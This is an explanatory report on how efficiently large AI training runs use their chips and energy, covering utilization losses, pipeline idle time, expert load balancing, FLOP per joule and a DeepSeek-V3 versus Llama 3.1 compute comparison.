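Better partitioning keeps the heaviest traffic on the fastest links. NVLink joins eight GPUs in a typical H100 server and 72 in a GB200 rack, so a group of 64 GPUs fits inside one GB200 rack but spans eight H100 servers. Placing a job's servers at random around a data centre can also slow it down. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a possible slowdown of two to three times on a 512-GPU cluster.

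DeepSeek changed its model to suit the network. It trained DeepSeek-V3 on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower NVLink. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) explains that each token goes to eight of 256 experts, which could be on eight different servers. DeepSeek restricted the router to experts on at most four servers, and a token going to two experts on the same server crosses the network only once. This at least halves the worst-case traffic but gives the router less freedom in choosing experts.

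The remaining traffic can overlap with computation. The network carries data for one part of the batch while the chip computes on another, and communication adds no time as long as it finishes before the computation does. In practice, moving data occupies some of the GPU's streaming multiprocessors, the blocks that contain its arithmetic units, leaving fewer for computation. DeepSeek assigned up to 20 of the H800's 132 streaming multiprocessors to communication during training.

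The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American AI company Reflection, describes the same conflict in reverse. A kernel for rescaling numbers occupied so many of these blocks that communication could not run alongside it. Reflection replaced it with a faster kernel that left some blocks free for communication. This shortened each training step by 10%, which raised MFU by a ninth.

### Idle pipeline stages

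Pipeline parallelism gives each chip, or group of chips, a consecutive run of the model's layers. The batch passes through these stages in small portions called micro-batches, as on an assembly line. The last stage has nothing to do until the first micro-batch reaches it, and the first stage has to wait at the end for the backward pass to return. With P stages and m micro-batches, *RPEG* (2026) gives the idle share as

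(P − 1) / (m + P − 1)

Four pipeline stages are idle 25% of the time with nine micro-batches and 15% with 17. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the same range as its rule of thumb for four stages.

Pipelines tend to sit idle more on larger clusters. A big run trains many copies of the model in parallel and splits each batch among them. Developers can't freely enlarge the batch, because that changes how the model learns, so more copies mean fewer micro-batches for each. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) reports that when Huawei trained a dense model on 8,192 of its Ascend chips, the pipeline was idle 30.45% of the time, and that interleaving reduced this to 6.8%. Each chip held six thin slices of the model from different depths instead of one thick slice, so a micro-batch reached the last chip in a fraction of the time.

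With v slices per chip, the idle share becomes (P − 1)/(vm + P − 1). With eight stages and 16 micro-batches, the idle share is 30.4% without interleaving and 6.8% with six slices, so Huawei probably used those settings. Doubling the number of copies would leave each with eight micro-batches and raise the idle share without interleaving to 47%.

Interleaving adds overhead because micro-batches move between chips more often, and NVIDIA finds that a moderate number of slices usually works best. Cutting the batch into smaller micro-batches also generally makes computation less efficient. *A Flexible Programmable Pipeline Parallelism Framework for Efficient DNN Training* (2025) compares several schedules on the same models and finds that they differ mainly in time spent waiting. Computing time was nearly equal, and the small differences came from the size of the micro-batches.

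### Uneven load and slow chips

The router in a mixture-of-experts model rarely sends every expert the same number of tokens, and the chips that hold the experts must all wait for the busiest one. If that chip receives 1.5 times the average load, the chips together run at no more than 67% of their capacity during the experts' part of the layer.

Developers commonly add a term to the training objective that penalizes uneven routing. They can also cap the number of tokens per expert and drop the excess, which speeds up training but changes what the model computes, because some tokens skip their assigned expert. Huawei instead predicted which experts would be busy and moved them between chips while training continued.

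*Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) combines this with better overlap of communication and more selective recomputation. Huawei raised MFU from 18.9% to 30.0% when training the 718-billion-parameter model. Throughput rose by a factor of 2.4, from 0.61 million to 1.46 million tokens per second. The cluster also grew from about 4,000 to 6,000 chips, so extra hardware accounts for a factor of 1.5 and higher utilization for a factor of 1.6.

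One slow chip can also delay the training of dense models, which have no experts to balance. *Step-Video-T2V Technical Report* (2025) reports an MFU of 32% for a video model, slightly below the developers' estimate, and attributes the shortfall to slow chips and the overhead of collecting measurements. A brief pause to clear unused memory can also hold up a cluster if it happens at different times on different chips. Reflection turned off Python's automatic clearing and instead cleared memory on all chips together every 50 steps.

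### Utilization from 2019 to 2026

The table lists published figures for runs and benchmarks. The figures for NVIDIA's Megatron-LM, PaLM (a Google language model) and MegaScale (a training system from ByteDance) are second-hand, from a reader's comment on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. The percentages for NVIDIA's 2026 benchmarks are the company's measured rates divided by the dense peaks, with the GB200's 8-bit peak taken as twice its 16-bit peak.

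| Year | Run or benchmark | Chips | Model type | Format | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Megatron-LM | 1 V100 | Dense | 16-bit | 30% |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | V100s, number uncertain | Dense | 16-bit | 20% |
| 2022 | PaLM | about 6,000 TPU v4 | Dense | 16-bit | 46% |
| 2024 | MegaScale | about 12,000 GPUs | Dense | 16-bit | 55% |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 8,192–16,384 H100 | Dense | 16-bit | 38–43% |
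| 2025 | Llama 4 Behemoth | 32,000 GPUs | Mixture of experts | 8-bit | 20% (39% of the 16-bit peak) |
| 2025 | Pangu Ultra | 8,192 Ascend | Dense | Not given | 43% |
| 2025 | Pangu Ultra MoE | about 6,000 Ascend | Mixture of experts | Not given | 30% |
| 2025 | Llama 3 405B, benchmark | 2,304 H100 | Dense | 16-bit | 54% |
| 2025 | Llama 3 405B, benchmark | 2,304 H100 | Dense | 8-bit | 43% |
| 2026 | Qwen3-235B, benchmark | 256 H100 | Mixture of experts | 16-bit | 32% |
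| 2026 | DeepSeek-V3, benchmark | 1,024 H100 | Mixture of experts | 8-bit | 19% |
| 2026 | DeepSeek-V3, benchmark | 256 GB200 | Mixture of experts | 16-bit | 34% |
| 2026 | DeepSeek-V3, benchmark | 256 GB200 | Mixture of experts | 8-bit | 21% |
| 2026 | Beam | 6,144 GB300 | Mixture of experts | 16-bit | 21% |

Most of the recent low values come from mixture-of-experts models or 8-bit formats. In the H100 benchmarks, the dense Llama 3 405B reached 54% utilization and the mixture-of-experts Qwen3 only 32%. The comparison is fairly direct, since both runs used 16-bit arithmetic and NVIDIA's own software. The gap is probably wider in production runs, because NVIDIA forced the router to spread tokens evenly, which removed the loss from uneven routing.

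Utilization also depends on the number format. In the benchmarks, DeepSeek-V3 ran on the GB200 at 857 TFLOP/s in the 16-bit format and 1,048 TFLOP/s in the 8-bit format. Training was 22% faster in the 8-bit format, but utilization fell from 34% to 21% because the chip's peak speed is twice as high in that format.

Beam, Reflection's model with 23.4 billion active parameters, is the table's only full training run on Blackwell chips. Its 21% utilization is a steady-state figure. The job recovered from interruptions 103 times in 21.9 days, and after each restart it typically took 34 minutes to reach 90% of its usual speed, which lowered average utilization to 18%. Goodput was 77%, so utilization over all the reserved hours should be about 14%. A calculation from the 23.8 trillion training tokens gives 13%.

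Each of Beam's GB300s performed about 470 TFLOP/s during steady training, or 21% of its 2,250 TFLOP/s peak. Meta got 400 TFLOP/s from each H100 when training Llama 3.1 405B, although the H100's peak is less than half the GB300's. The difference in model type explains part of Beam's lower utilization.

Reflection also reports 13.7% for later training on sequences of 32,000 tokens and 7.7% at 512,000, but it counts only the parameter term. Leaving out attention can be misleading. In NVIDIA's GB300 benchmarks of Qwen3, going from 4,096 to 131,072 tokens raised the rate from 974 to 1,150 TFLOP/s per GPU with attention included. The longer run would come out at only 205 TFLOP/s if the calculation counted just the 22 billion active parameters. The drop in Beam's utilization at long context is therefore weak evidence of worse engineering.

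### How much of compute growth comes from utilization

Epoch AI has divided the growth in training compute among its causes, using 63 models released since 2018 that were each among the ten largest by compute at the time. It fitted an exponential trend to each factor:

| Factor | Growth per year | 10th–90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Peak rate per chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48 |
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91 |
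| Length of the run | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71 |
| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17× | 3.74–4.62 |

On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about two-fifths of the growth, longer runs for a third, and faster chips for the rest. The product of the three growth rates is 3.65, somewhat less than the 4.17 measured directly. Epoch AI attributes the difference to gaps in the data, since few developers disclose every factor.

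Utilization is a possible fourth factor. Epoch AI had estimates for only 22 models and found that utilization grew 1.1× a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.0 to 1.2. At that rate, it would account for about 7% of compute growth. Multiplying 3.65 by 1.1 gives 4.01, which closes most of the gap, but this is weak evidence for utilization's role because missing data could also explain the gap. Epoch AI left utilization out of its main analysis because the data were poor and the effect was small.

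Small yearly differences add up, however. Over six years, growth of 1.1× a year compounds to 1.8×. Epoch AI's interval is wide enough to include anything from no improvement in utilization to a tripling over that period.

### Does flat utilization mean little engineering progress?

The comment on Byrnes' post concludes more firmly that system efficiency has improved by about 2×, based on runs ranging from Megatron-LM's 30% utilization to MegaScale's 55%. An earlier version of the post had suggested an improvement of up to 20×.

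The list is weak support for that number, because a trend drawn through so few runs depends mainly on which ones are included. The list starts with a single V100, which loses no time to communication with other chips, and it leaves out GPT-3. If the trend starts at GPT-3 instead, utilization rises by a factor of 2.8 in the four years to MegaScale, from 20% to 55%, but hardly changes in the six years to Beam.

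Byrnes accepts that utilization has stayed roughly constant but disputes the conclusions drawn from it. He compares engineers to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run to stay where she is. Faster chips and larger clusters lower utilization, and engineers work to bring it back up. In his example, a company trains at 60% utilization, buys more chips and falls to 40%, then improves its software until it is back at 60%. An outsider sees no change, although the engineers have made the new cluster 1.5 times as productive as it was at 40%.

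The comment itself grants that most optimization work offsets communication overhead, so the two sides disagree less about what happened than about what to call progress. Let U₁ be utilization on the old cluster, U₂ utilization on the new one, and U* what the old software would have achieved on the new cluster. Then

U₂ / U₁ = (U₂ / U*) × (U* / U₁)

The ratio U₂/U* measures the engineers' contribution, and U*/U₁ measures the effect of the new hardware and model. In Byrnes' example, these ratios are 1.5 and 0.67. Published series contain U₁ and U₂ but almost never U*, because measuring it would require training a large model on the new cluster with outdated software. A comparison across clusters therefore can't show how much the engineers contributed.

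Tests on fixed hardware can show how much software improves utilization. Patel and Nishball report that when GPT-3 was trained on the same 128 H100s with successive versions of NVIDIA's software, 16-bit MFU rose from 34% to 54% between January and December 2024, and 8-bit MFU rose from 29.5% to 39.5%. They credit better kernels and communication routines that occupy less of the chip, among other changes. For the GB300, Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Blackwell GB300 Sets New AI Training Records* relays NVIDIA's claim of a rise from 1,088 to 1,648 TFLOP/s per GPU between November 2025 and June 2026. The 16-bit and GB300 gains are each roughly 1.5× within a year. All these results come from the manufacturer's own tests, and a team with less specialized staff might gain less, or gain it later.

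These results contradict the idea that engineering adds little. Whether new hardware cancels the gains, as Byrnes supposes, depends on the kind of growth. Llama 3 405B stayed at about 54% utilization when the cluster grew from 576 to 2,304 H100s. Between 64 and roughly 2,000 GPUs, Llama 3 70B fell only from 54.5% to 53.7% in the 16-bit format and from 38.1% to 35.5% in the 8-bit one. Size alone reduced utilization little here, but Patel and Nishball enlarged the batch along with the cluster, which keeps the pipeline full. When the batch can't grow, as in Huawei's case, utilization falls much more.

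Faster chips probably lower utilization more than larger clusters do. Suppose a chip spends 60% of each training step on matrix multiplication at its peak rate and 40% on everything else. A new chip multiplies 2.5 times as fast, but its memory and network are no faster. The step now takes 0.24 + 0.40 = 0.64 of the old time, and utilization falls from 60% to 37.5%. To restore it, engineers would have to make everything else 2.5 times as fast too. This example exaggerates the problem because memory does get faster between generations, but the network between servers may not. DeepSeek's H800s and Reflection's GB300s both had 400 gigabits per second of network bandwidth per GPU, although the GB300's 16-bit peak is more than twice the H800's.

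Byrnes also argues that optimizations can't sustain exponential growth, because utilization can't exceed 100%. This is true for a given chip, model and number format. A run at 34% utilization can improve by at most a factor of 2.9, and one at 54% by 1.9. The practical limit is lower because steps other than matrix multiplication also take time. Patel and Nishball's later results fit this argument, since training of Llama 3 8B on H100s improved only slightly between November 2024 and April 2025.

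Byrnes's estimates of the possible gains are guesses, and he stresses that he has never trained a language model. He suggests perhaps 20× over a careless first implementation, and 3× over the implementation many months later, once the easy improvements have been made. If the 20× came from utilization alone, utilization would have to start at 5% or less. But his category also includes quantization, the use of smaller number formats, which can speed up training by raising the peak rate even as utilization falls.

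The ceiling applies separately to each combination of chip, model and format. A new chip usually lowers utilization and leaves engineers room to gain another 1.5×, and this can happen with every generation. Multiplying these gains together would give a large number even if utilization had not risen overall, and adding the growth in peak rates would count some of the same progress twice. Utilization has little room left to contribute to compute growth. At Epoch AI's central estimate of 1.1× a year, a run at 40% would reach 70% in about six years and 100% in less than ten.

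## Dividing by energy instead of hours

Chips use electricity as well as time, and a data centre's power supply limits how many of them can run at once. FLOP per joule measures how much arithmetic a run got out of its energy:

FLOP per joule = training compute / (average power × time)

A watt is one joule per second, so watts times seconds gives joules. If N chips run for t seconds, the training compute is N × t × U × p, where U is utilization and p is the peak rate. The energy is N × t × P, where P is the average power per chip, including the chip's share of everything else that the run kept switched on. The number of chips and the time cancel:

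FLOP per joule = U × p / P

Like FLOP per chip-hour, compute divided by energy does not measure the quality of the model. It adds the quantity P, whose published values differ in how much equipment they cover and whether they were measured. U and P must cover the same hours, so if the energy includes restarts and idle time, U must be the lower utilization over all those hours.

### Chip, server or building

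Epoch AI estimates how a large AI data centre uses power at peak operation, mostly from NVIDIA's specifications for GB200 systems. A server uses 1.53 times as much power as its GPUs because it also contains CPUs and connections between chips. Network switches and management computers outside the servers multiply that figure by 1.14, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses multiply it by another 1.4. The whole data centre therefore uses 2.44 times as much power as its GPUs, which account for about 41% of the total.

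The factor for the building is its power usage effectiveness (PUE), the facility's total power divided by the power of its computing equipment. PUE is usually averaged over a year, which gives a lower figure than Epoch AI's peak value. Patterson and colleagues give a US average of 1.59 for 2020 and 1.11 for a Google data centre in Iowa. Moving a job from the average US data centre to the Iowa one would raise its FLOP per joule by 43% on identical computers.

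For that reason, *MLPerf Power* (Tschand, Rajan and colleagues, 2024) leaves PUE out of its benchmark, which compares machines rather than buildings. But the two aren't always easy to separate. A server's measured power includes its own fans, while a liquid-cooled server gets much of its cooling from the building. Liquid cooling can therefore improve a server's measured efficiency partly because the energy the building uses to cool it isn't counted.

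Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured the power of each GPU at least several times a second while training Olmo 3, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI. They multiplied this by 1.74 to account for the other computing equipment and by the data centre operator's PUE of 1.2. Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter model took about 1.05 million H100-hours and 1,423 megawatt-hours (MWh). That averages 1,355 watts per GPU, of which the GPU itself drew about 649.

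Their cost summary has no operation count, so the last column below uses an assumed utilization of 35% of the 16-bit peak, the value for Llama 3.1 405B over all its GPU-hours.

| What the power includes | Multiple of GPU power | Watts per GPU | FLOP per joule at 35% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU only | 1 | 649 | 533 billion |
| Server | 1.53 | 993 | 349 billion |
| All computing equipment | 1.74 | 1,129 | 307 billion |
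| Whole building | 2.09 | 1,355 | 255 billion |

The choice of boundary alone changes the result by a factor of 2.1. Only the GPU's power was measured. The factor of 1.74 is Epoch AI's 1.53 × 1.14, taken from the specifications of a newer system than the H100 servers that trained Olmo 3, but it is still plausible for those servers. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024) reports a maximum of 8.4 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s. If all eight were drawing their rated 700 watts, the server used 1.5 times the power of its GPUs.

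Energy totals also depend on which work they include. *LLM360 K2* (2025) gives 430.8 MWh for pretraining a 65-billion-parameter model and another 129.3 MWh for 30 extra days spent dealing with sudden rises in the training error. Counting the extra energy but not the extra operations would lower FLOP per joule by 23%. For Olmo 3, experiments and failed runs took 82% of the GPU-hours, not counting those spent generating training data. The compute of the final run therefore can't be divided by the energy of the whole project.

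### Rated power, average power and peaks

A chip's specification gives its thermal design power (TDP), the amount of heat its cooling must be able to remove. TDP is a design limit, and Tschand and colleagues call it a myth that TDP reflects ordinary use. A server's power supplies are rated even higher, because they need spare capacity for sudden spikes and for the failure of one unit.

Measured power is usually lower than rated power. The H100 server drew at most 8.4 kilowatts, 18% below its rated 10.2 kilowatts, even with the GPUs close to fully busy. Olmo 3's H100s averaged 93% of their rated power. *LLM360 K2* reports about 340 watts for each A100, a chip rated at 400. Morrison and colleagues point out that Meta, in its reports on the Llama models, assumed the GPUs drew their full rated power throughout training. If those GPUs drew the same fraction of their rated power as Olmo 3's, this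 assumption would overstate the energy by 8%.

Short power peaks matter when sizing cables and power supplies, but they barely affect total energy, which depends on average power. A single reading can fall on a peak or in a pause, so measuring energy requires sampling power often and adding up the samples over the whole run.

### Why waiting chips still use energy

A chip that isn't calculating still needs power to refresh its memory, and current leaks through its transistors. The server's CPU and fans keep running too. A chip with low utilization is more often moving data than idle, and moving data also takes power.

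A chip's power draw can depend only weakly on its rate of arithmetic. When Patterson and colleagues trained translation models on Google's TPU v2, the Evolved Transformer did arithmetic 17% more slowly than Transformer (Big) but drew only 1% less power (227 watts per chip instead of 229, including the chip's share of the server). On the P100 GPU, the Evolved Transformer's rate was 30% lower and its power 8% lower.

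When power hardly changes, FLOP per joule is nearly proportional to utilization. If utilization halves and power drops by only 10%, the same training compute takes 1.8 times the energy.

Chips that sit idle for long periods save more power. In the last stage of training Olmo 3's reasoning model, some GPUs generated answers and others used those answers to update the model. The GPUs updating the model spent about 75% of the time waiting and averaged 130–220 watts, compared with an estimated 600 watts for those generating answers. They therefore used 22–37% of the power of a busy GPU while working about 25% of the time, so a GPU's own power can fall roughly in line with its work.

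When a GPU is waiting, the power drawn by the rest of the server probably can't fall by as large a proportion as the GPU's own. Morrison and colleagues multiply GPU power by 1.74 here as well, which adds 444 watts for other equipment when a GPU draws 600 watts, but only 130 watts when it is waiting and draws 175. If CPUs, fans and switches draw nearly the same power in both cases, this method understates the energy used while GPUs wait.

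### GPT-3's energy and a newer run

Patterson and colleagues estimate GPT-3's energy from 10,000 V100s running for 14.8 days at 330 watts each, in a building with a PUE of 1.10:

10,000 × 14.8 × 24 hours × 330 W × 1.10 ≈ 1,290 MWh

"Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training" estimates that training GPT-3 used 1,287 MWh, or 4.63 × 10¹² joules. Dividing GPT-3's 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP by that energy gives 68 billion FLOP per joule.

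The number of GPUs was a guess, and the 14.8 days followed from it, but neither affects the ratio. The calculation reduces to the rate of one chip divided by its power:

24.6 × 10¹² / (330 × 1.10) ≈ 68 × 10⁹ FLOP per joule

All three inputs came privately from OpenAI.

The table compares GPT-3 with the pretraining of Olmo 3 32B, with power for the whole building in both cases.

| Factor | GPT-3, V100 | Olmo 3 32B, H100 | Effect on FLOP per joule |
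|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit rate | 125 TFLOP/s | 989 TFLOP/s | × 7.9 |
| Power per chip | 363 W | 1,355 W | ÷ 3.7 |
| Number format | 16-bit | 16-bit (assumed) | × 1 |
| Utilization | 20% | 35% (assumed) | × 1.8 |
| FLOP per joule | 68 billion | 255 billion | × 3.8 |

The H100's rated speed is 7.9 times as high, but it uses 3.7 times as much power, so the chips and the equipment around them account for a factor of 2.1. Utilization accounts for a slightly smaller factor, which is the least certain number in the comparison. The total gain would be 3.2-fold at 30% utilization and 5.4-fold at 50%.

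The number format contributes nothing here, because OpenAI already trained GPT-3 with 16-bit arithmetic. Later moves to 8-bit formats doubled the peak rate and should raise FLOP per joule, but probably by much less. If power stayed the same, the 22% speed-up in NVIDIA's GB200 benchmark of DeepSeek-V3 would raise FLOP per joule by 22%.

The two power figures may not cover the same equipment. Patterson and colleagues label the 330 watts as system power, including memory, fans, the network interface and the CPU. But in their appendix they report only that OpenAI measured V100s running GPT-3 at 330 watts, and a V100 is rated at 300 watts. If the GPU ran near its rating, only about 30 watts were left for its share of the server and network, whereas Olmo 3's estimate allows 480 watts.

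Applying the 1.74 multiplier to a V100 at 300 watts would give 574 watts, including the building's overhead. GPT-3's efficiency would then be 43 billion FLOP per joule, and the total gain would be 6-fold instead of 3.8-fold. The chips' contribution would rise from 2.1-fold to about 3.4-fold. The uncertainty about what OpenAI's figure covers therefore matters nearly as much as the uncertainty about utilization.

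### Epoch AI's series of training power

Few developers publish measured power, so Epoch AI calculates it. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database, gives the formula:

Training power = PUE × server overhead × rated power per chip × number of chips

The server overhead is 1.82 for any run on more than one chip. It comes from NVIDIA's H100 server, which is rated at 10.2 kilowatts and contains eight GPUs rated at 700 watts each. The PUE depends only on the year of publication, falling from 1.23 in 2008 to 1.08 in 2025. The result is an estimate of peak power.

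Epoch AI estimates that the power needed to train frontier models grew 2.1-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.9 to 2.2. The trend is based on 45 models released since 2010 that were among the ten largest by training compute at the time. A robustness check with the same criterion gives 2.0, with an interval of 1.7 to 2.4. The power estimates range from about 390 watts for Deep Autoencoders, a 2011 image model from the University of Toronto, to about 110 megawatts for xAI's Grok 3 in 2025. Most of the growth came from using more chips, since power per chip rose by only a few percent a year.

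Training compute grew about fourfold a year, while power per unit of compute roughly halved each year. Epoch AI attributes the decline to three changes over ten years: a 12-fold improvement in hardware efficiency, an 8-fold gain from lower-precision number formats, and training runs that became four times as long.

Longer runs don't save energy, though, because a run that takes twice as long at half the power uses the same number of joules. Leaving out run length gives a 96-fold improvement in FLOP per joule over ten years, or about 1.6-fold a year. The division between causes is rough. In a separate analysis of compute growth, Epoch AI estimated that runs had lengthened by 1.53× a year since 2018, which would make them about 20 times as long after seven years.

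Utilization isn't one of the three causes, and the power formula doesn't include it, so a run at 20% utilization gets the same power estimate as one at 50% on the same chips. For GPT-3, the series gives 4.8 megawatts, a third more than the 3.6 megawatts calculated from Patterson and colleagues' inputs.

### When the ratio returns the specification sheet

Dividing Epoch AI's power estimates by the number of chips gives about 1,340 watts per chip for Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4 Behemoth and Apertus 70B, an open model from Swiss universities and their national supercomputing centre. The three runs probably did not all draw the same power, because one trained a dense model in 16-bit, one trained a mixture of experts in 8-bit and one used a different version of the chip. The estimates agree because they use nearly the same PUE, the same overhead and the same 700-watt rating.

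This becomes a problem for FLOP per joule when the compute is also an estimate from chip-hours. Let k be the combined overhead of server and building:

(N × t × assumed U × p) / (N × t × k × rated power) = assumed U × p / (k × rated power)

When compute and energy are both calculated from GPU time, the GPU time cancels out of their ratio. Epoch AI's documentation estimates the compute of OpenAI's image model ImageGPT from 2,500 V100-days at an assumed 30% utilization, which gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. If the energy also came from the formula, with 300 watts per V100, each GPU would account for about 610 watts and the run would achieve 61 billion FLOP per joule. Every other V100 run from 2020 with the same assumptions would get the same result, whatever its length.

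That is close to GPT-3's 68 billion only because two differences nearly cancel. The assumed utilization is about 1.5 times GPT-3's, and the modelled power is about 1.7 times OpenAI's figure.

Specifications can even rank two chips' energy efficiency in the wrong order. Patterson and colleagues found that the V100 was 1.5 times as efficient as Google's TPU v3 when judged by peak rate divided by TDP. But in measurements on large language models, the TPU v3 was twice as efficient.

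The ratio is more informative if the compute is calculated from the model and its data instead of from chip-hours. *Apertus* (2025) calculates it this way and reports 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP for 15 trillion tokens, but it assumes an average of 560 watts per module. Its energy figure of 5 gigawatt-hours is for a projected run of 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, or 8.8 million GPU-hours. The actual run used about 6 million, not counting failures and some other overhead. Dividing the compute by the projected energy gives 374 billion FLOP per joule, while 6 million hours at 560 watts would give 557 billion. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) multiplies about 2 million GPU-hours of further training by the same 560 watts to get 1.1 gigawatt-hours, so this energy figure adds no information to the GPU-hours.

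### Measuring the energy to finish a task

MLPerf is a set of industry benchmarks for machine-learning hardware and software. Its power benchmark for training measures the energy used to complete a specified task, so nobody has to count operations or assume a utilization rate.

Tschand and colleagues describe a method that uses the monitoring equipment already built into a cluster, since attaching a separate meter to every server would be impractical. Participants record each server's power between the logged start and end of training, and the benchmark's software adds up the readings. Participants can estimate the power of network switches if they can't measure it, but they must document how. The total excludes separate storage servers, the building's cooling and data preparation, so it is lower than a whole-building figure for the same run.

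In one set of results, fine-tuning (further training) Llama 2 70B on 64 times as many accelerators took 93% less time but used 3.8 times as much energy. Accelerator-hours rose by a factor of about 4.5 (64 × 0.07). Energy rose less, so average power per accelerator, including its share of the servers and switches, must have fallen by about 15%.

If both systems performed the same number of operations, utilization was about 78% lower on the large one than on the small one. This drop saved about 15% of the power. Tschand and colleagues attribute the extra energy to chips spending more time communicating and to additional switches. Larger systems may also need more operations to finish the task, in which case utilization fell by less.

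Energy measurements of AI training are still scarce. Of the 1,841 results that Tschand and colleagues analyse, only 12 are for training, and the rest are for running finished models. The training systems with power measurements drew up to 500 kilowatts. The largest systems in the ordinary speed benchmark drew an estimated 10 megawatts, but their operators submitted no power data.

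## What the ratio leaves out

Neither FLOP per chip-hour nor FLOP per joule shows whether a model could have been trained with less compute. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B have almost the same FLOP per chip-hour, but DeepSeek-V3 took only about a twelfth as much compute to train.

### Two runs with the same ratio

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 37 billion active parameters (out of 671 billion), 14.8 trillion training tokens and 2.664 million H800 GPU-hours for pre-training. The table shows the resulting ratio beside the earlier calculation for Llama.

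| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 405 billion | 37 billion |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.29 × 10²⁴ |
| GPU-hours | 30.84 million (H100) | 2.664 million (H800) |
| FLOP per GPU-hour | 1.23 × 10¹⁸ | 1.23 × 10¹⁸ |

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies its own scaling formulas to DeepSeek-V3 and gets 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 12% less than the figure in the table. It also gets about 2.5 million GPU-hours, but that number depends on an assumed speed per GPU, so it doesn't confirm the hours DeepSeek reported.

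DeepSeek may also have calculated its GPU-hours instead of taking them from a log. Its report gives a rate of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, which for 14.8 trillion tokens comes to exactly the reported 2.664 million. If DeepSeek calculated the total from a steady rate, it leaves out any time lost to hardware failures, which Llama's total presumably includes.

The close match also depends on leaving out attention. DeepSeek-V3 has wide attention layers for its number of active parameters. When all pairs of tokens are counted, attention adds about 28% to its operations at the 4,096-token length used in pre-training, compared with 8% for Llama. With attention included, DeepSeek-V3 performed 1.57 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per GPU-hour, 18% more than Llama's 1.33 × 10¹⁸, and its total compute is a tenth of Llama's instead of a twelfth. Either way, the ratio reflects almost none of the difference in compute.

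DeepSeek tested the pre-trained base versions of the two models with the same software and settings. Both models date from 2024, so the scores are only of historical interest.

| Test | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 84.4 | 87.1 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 82.7 | 82.9 |
| RACE-High (reading comprehension) | 56.8 | 51.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.9 | 65.2 |
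| MATH (competition mathematics) | 49.0 | 61.6 |
| C-Eval (exam questions in Chinese) | 72.5 | 90.1 |
| Pile-test (predicting text, bits per byte, lower is better) | 0.542 | 0.548 |

DeepSeek-V3 did better on 22 of the 32 tests, including all nine in programming and mathematics. Llama did better on nine, and they tied on one. DeepSeek ran the tests itself, and a company's choice of tests can favour its own model. But Llama would have to be far better than these scores suggest to justify more than ten times the compute.

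### What could explain the gap

Nearly all the difference in compute comes from the number of active parameters, since the two models trained on similar numbers of tokens. This doesn't explain how a model that uses 37 billion parameters per token could match one that uses 405 billion.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) puts DeepSeek-V3's compute-equivalent gain over Llama at about 11, meaning that Llama's method would need about 11 times as much compute to perform as well. The paper defines the gain as a ratio of compute but calculates this one from GPU-hours, which works only because the two runs have nearly the same FLOP per GPU-hour. If DeepSeek had got twice as many FLOP from each GPU-hour, the same calculation would have given a gain of about 22, even though the model needed no less compute.

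The mixture-of-experts design probably explains much of the gap. Sanderson and colleagues put more trust in an older comparison, in which Google's Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model, trained about seven times as fast as a dense model with the same FLOP per token. They also cite an earlier DeepSeek model that matched the dense LLaMA2 7B with 40% of the compute, a 2.5-fold gain. If either figure carried over to DeepSeek-V3, other causes would have to explain a remaining factor of 1.7 to 4.6. This range is rough because both experiments used much smaller models.

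DeepSeek tested two of the other possible causes separately. The first was balancing the load between experts without adding a penalty to the training objective. This raised a 229-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 70.7 to 74.5 with the same number of training tokens. The second was training the model to predict two tokens ahead instead of one, which raised the HumanEval score of a model of the same size from 44.5 to 53.7 but slightly lowered its MMLU score. Neither result directly gives a saving in compute.

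The effect of the training data is harder to separate from the effect of the model's design. DeepSeek says it used a larger share of mathematics and programming text than it did for its previous model, and DeepSeek-V3 has some of its largest leads over Llama in these subjects. To separate them, someone would have to train a dense model on DeepSeek's data or a mixture of experts on Meta's. The chips can't explain the difference in compute, since they affect only how long the arithmetic takes.

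The same tests contain a clearer example of how training data affects scores. DeepSeek-V2, an older model with 21 billion active parameters, scored 81.4 on C-Eval, a Chinese-language test, compared with Llama's 72.5. On MMLU, a mostly similar test in English, Llama led 84.4 to 78.4. The likely reason is that DeepSeek-V2 was trained on much more Chinese text. An operation counts the same in FLOP per chip-hour whether the model is training on Chinese text, English text, or text that teaches it nothing.

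### When a lower ratio means a cheaper run

FLOP per chip-hour fell when the Evolved Transformer replaced Transformer (Big), although the new network took fewer chip-hours. Switching to a mixture of experts can have a larger effect. Suppose a company trains a dense model with 10²⁴ FLOP at 45% utilization. It then finds a mixture-of-experts model that reaches the same performance with 4 × 10²³ FLOP but runs at only 30% utilization. On H100s with a 16-bit peak of 989 TFLOP/s, the switch cuts training from about 624,000 chip-hours to about 374,000, even though FLOP per chip-hour falls by a third.

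| | Dense | Mixture of experts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²³ | −60% |
| Utilization | 45% | 30% | −33% |
| FLOP per chip-hour | 1.60 × 10¹⁸ | 1.07 × 10¹⁸ | −33% |
| Chip-hours | 624,000 | 374,000 | −40% |

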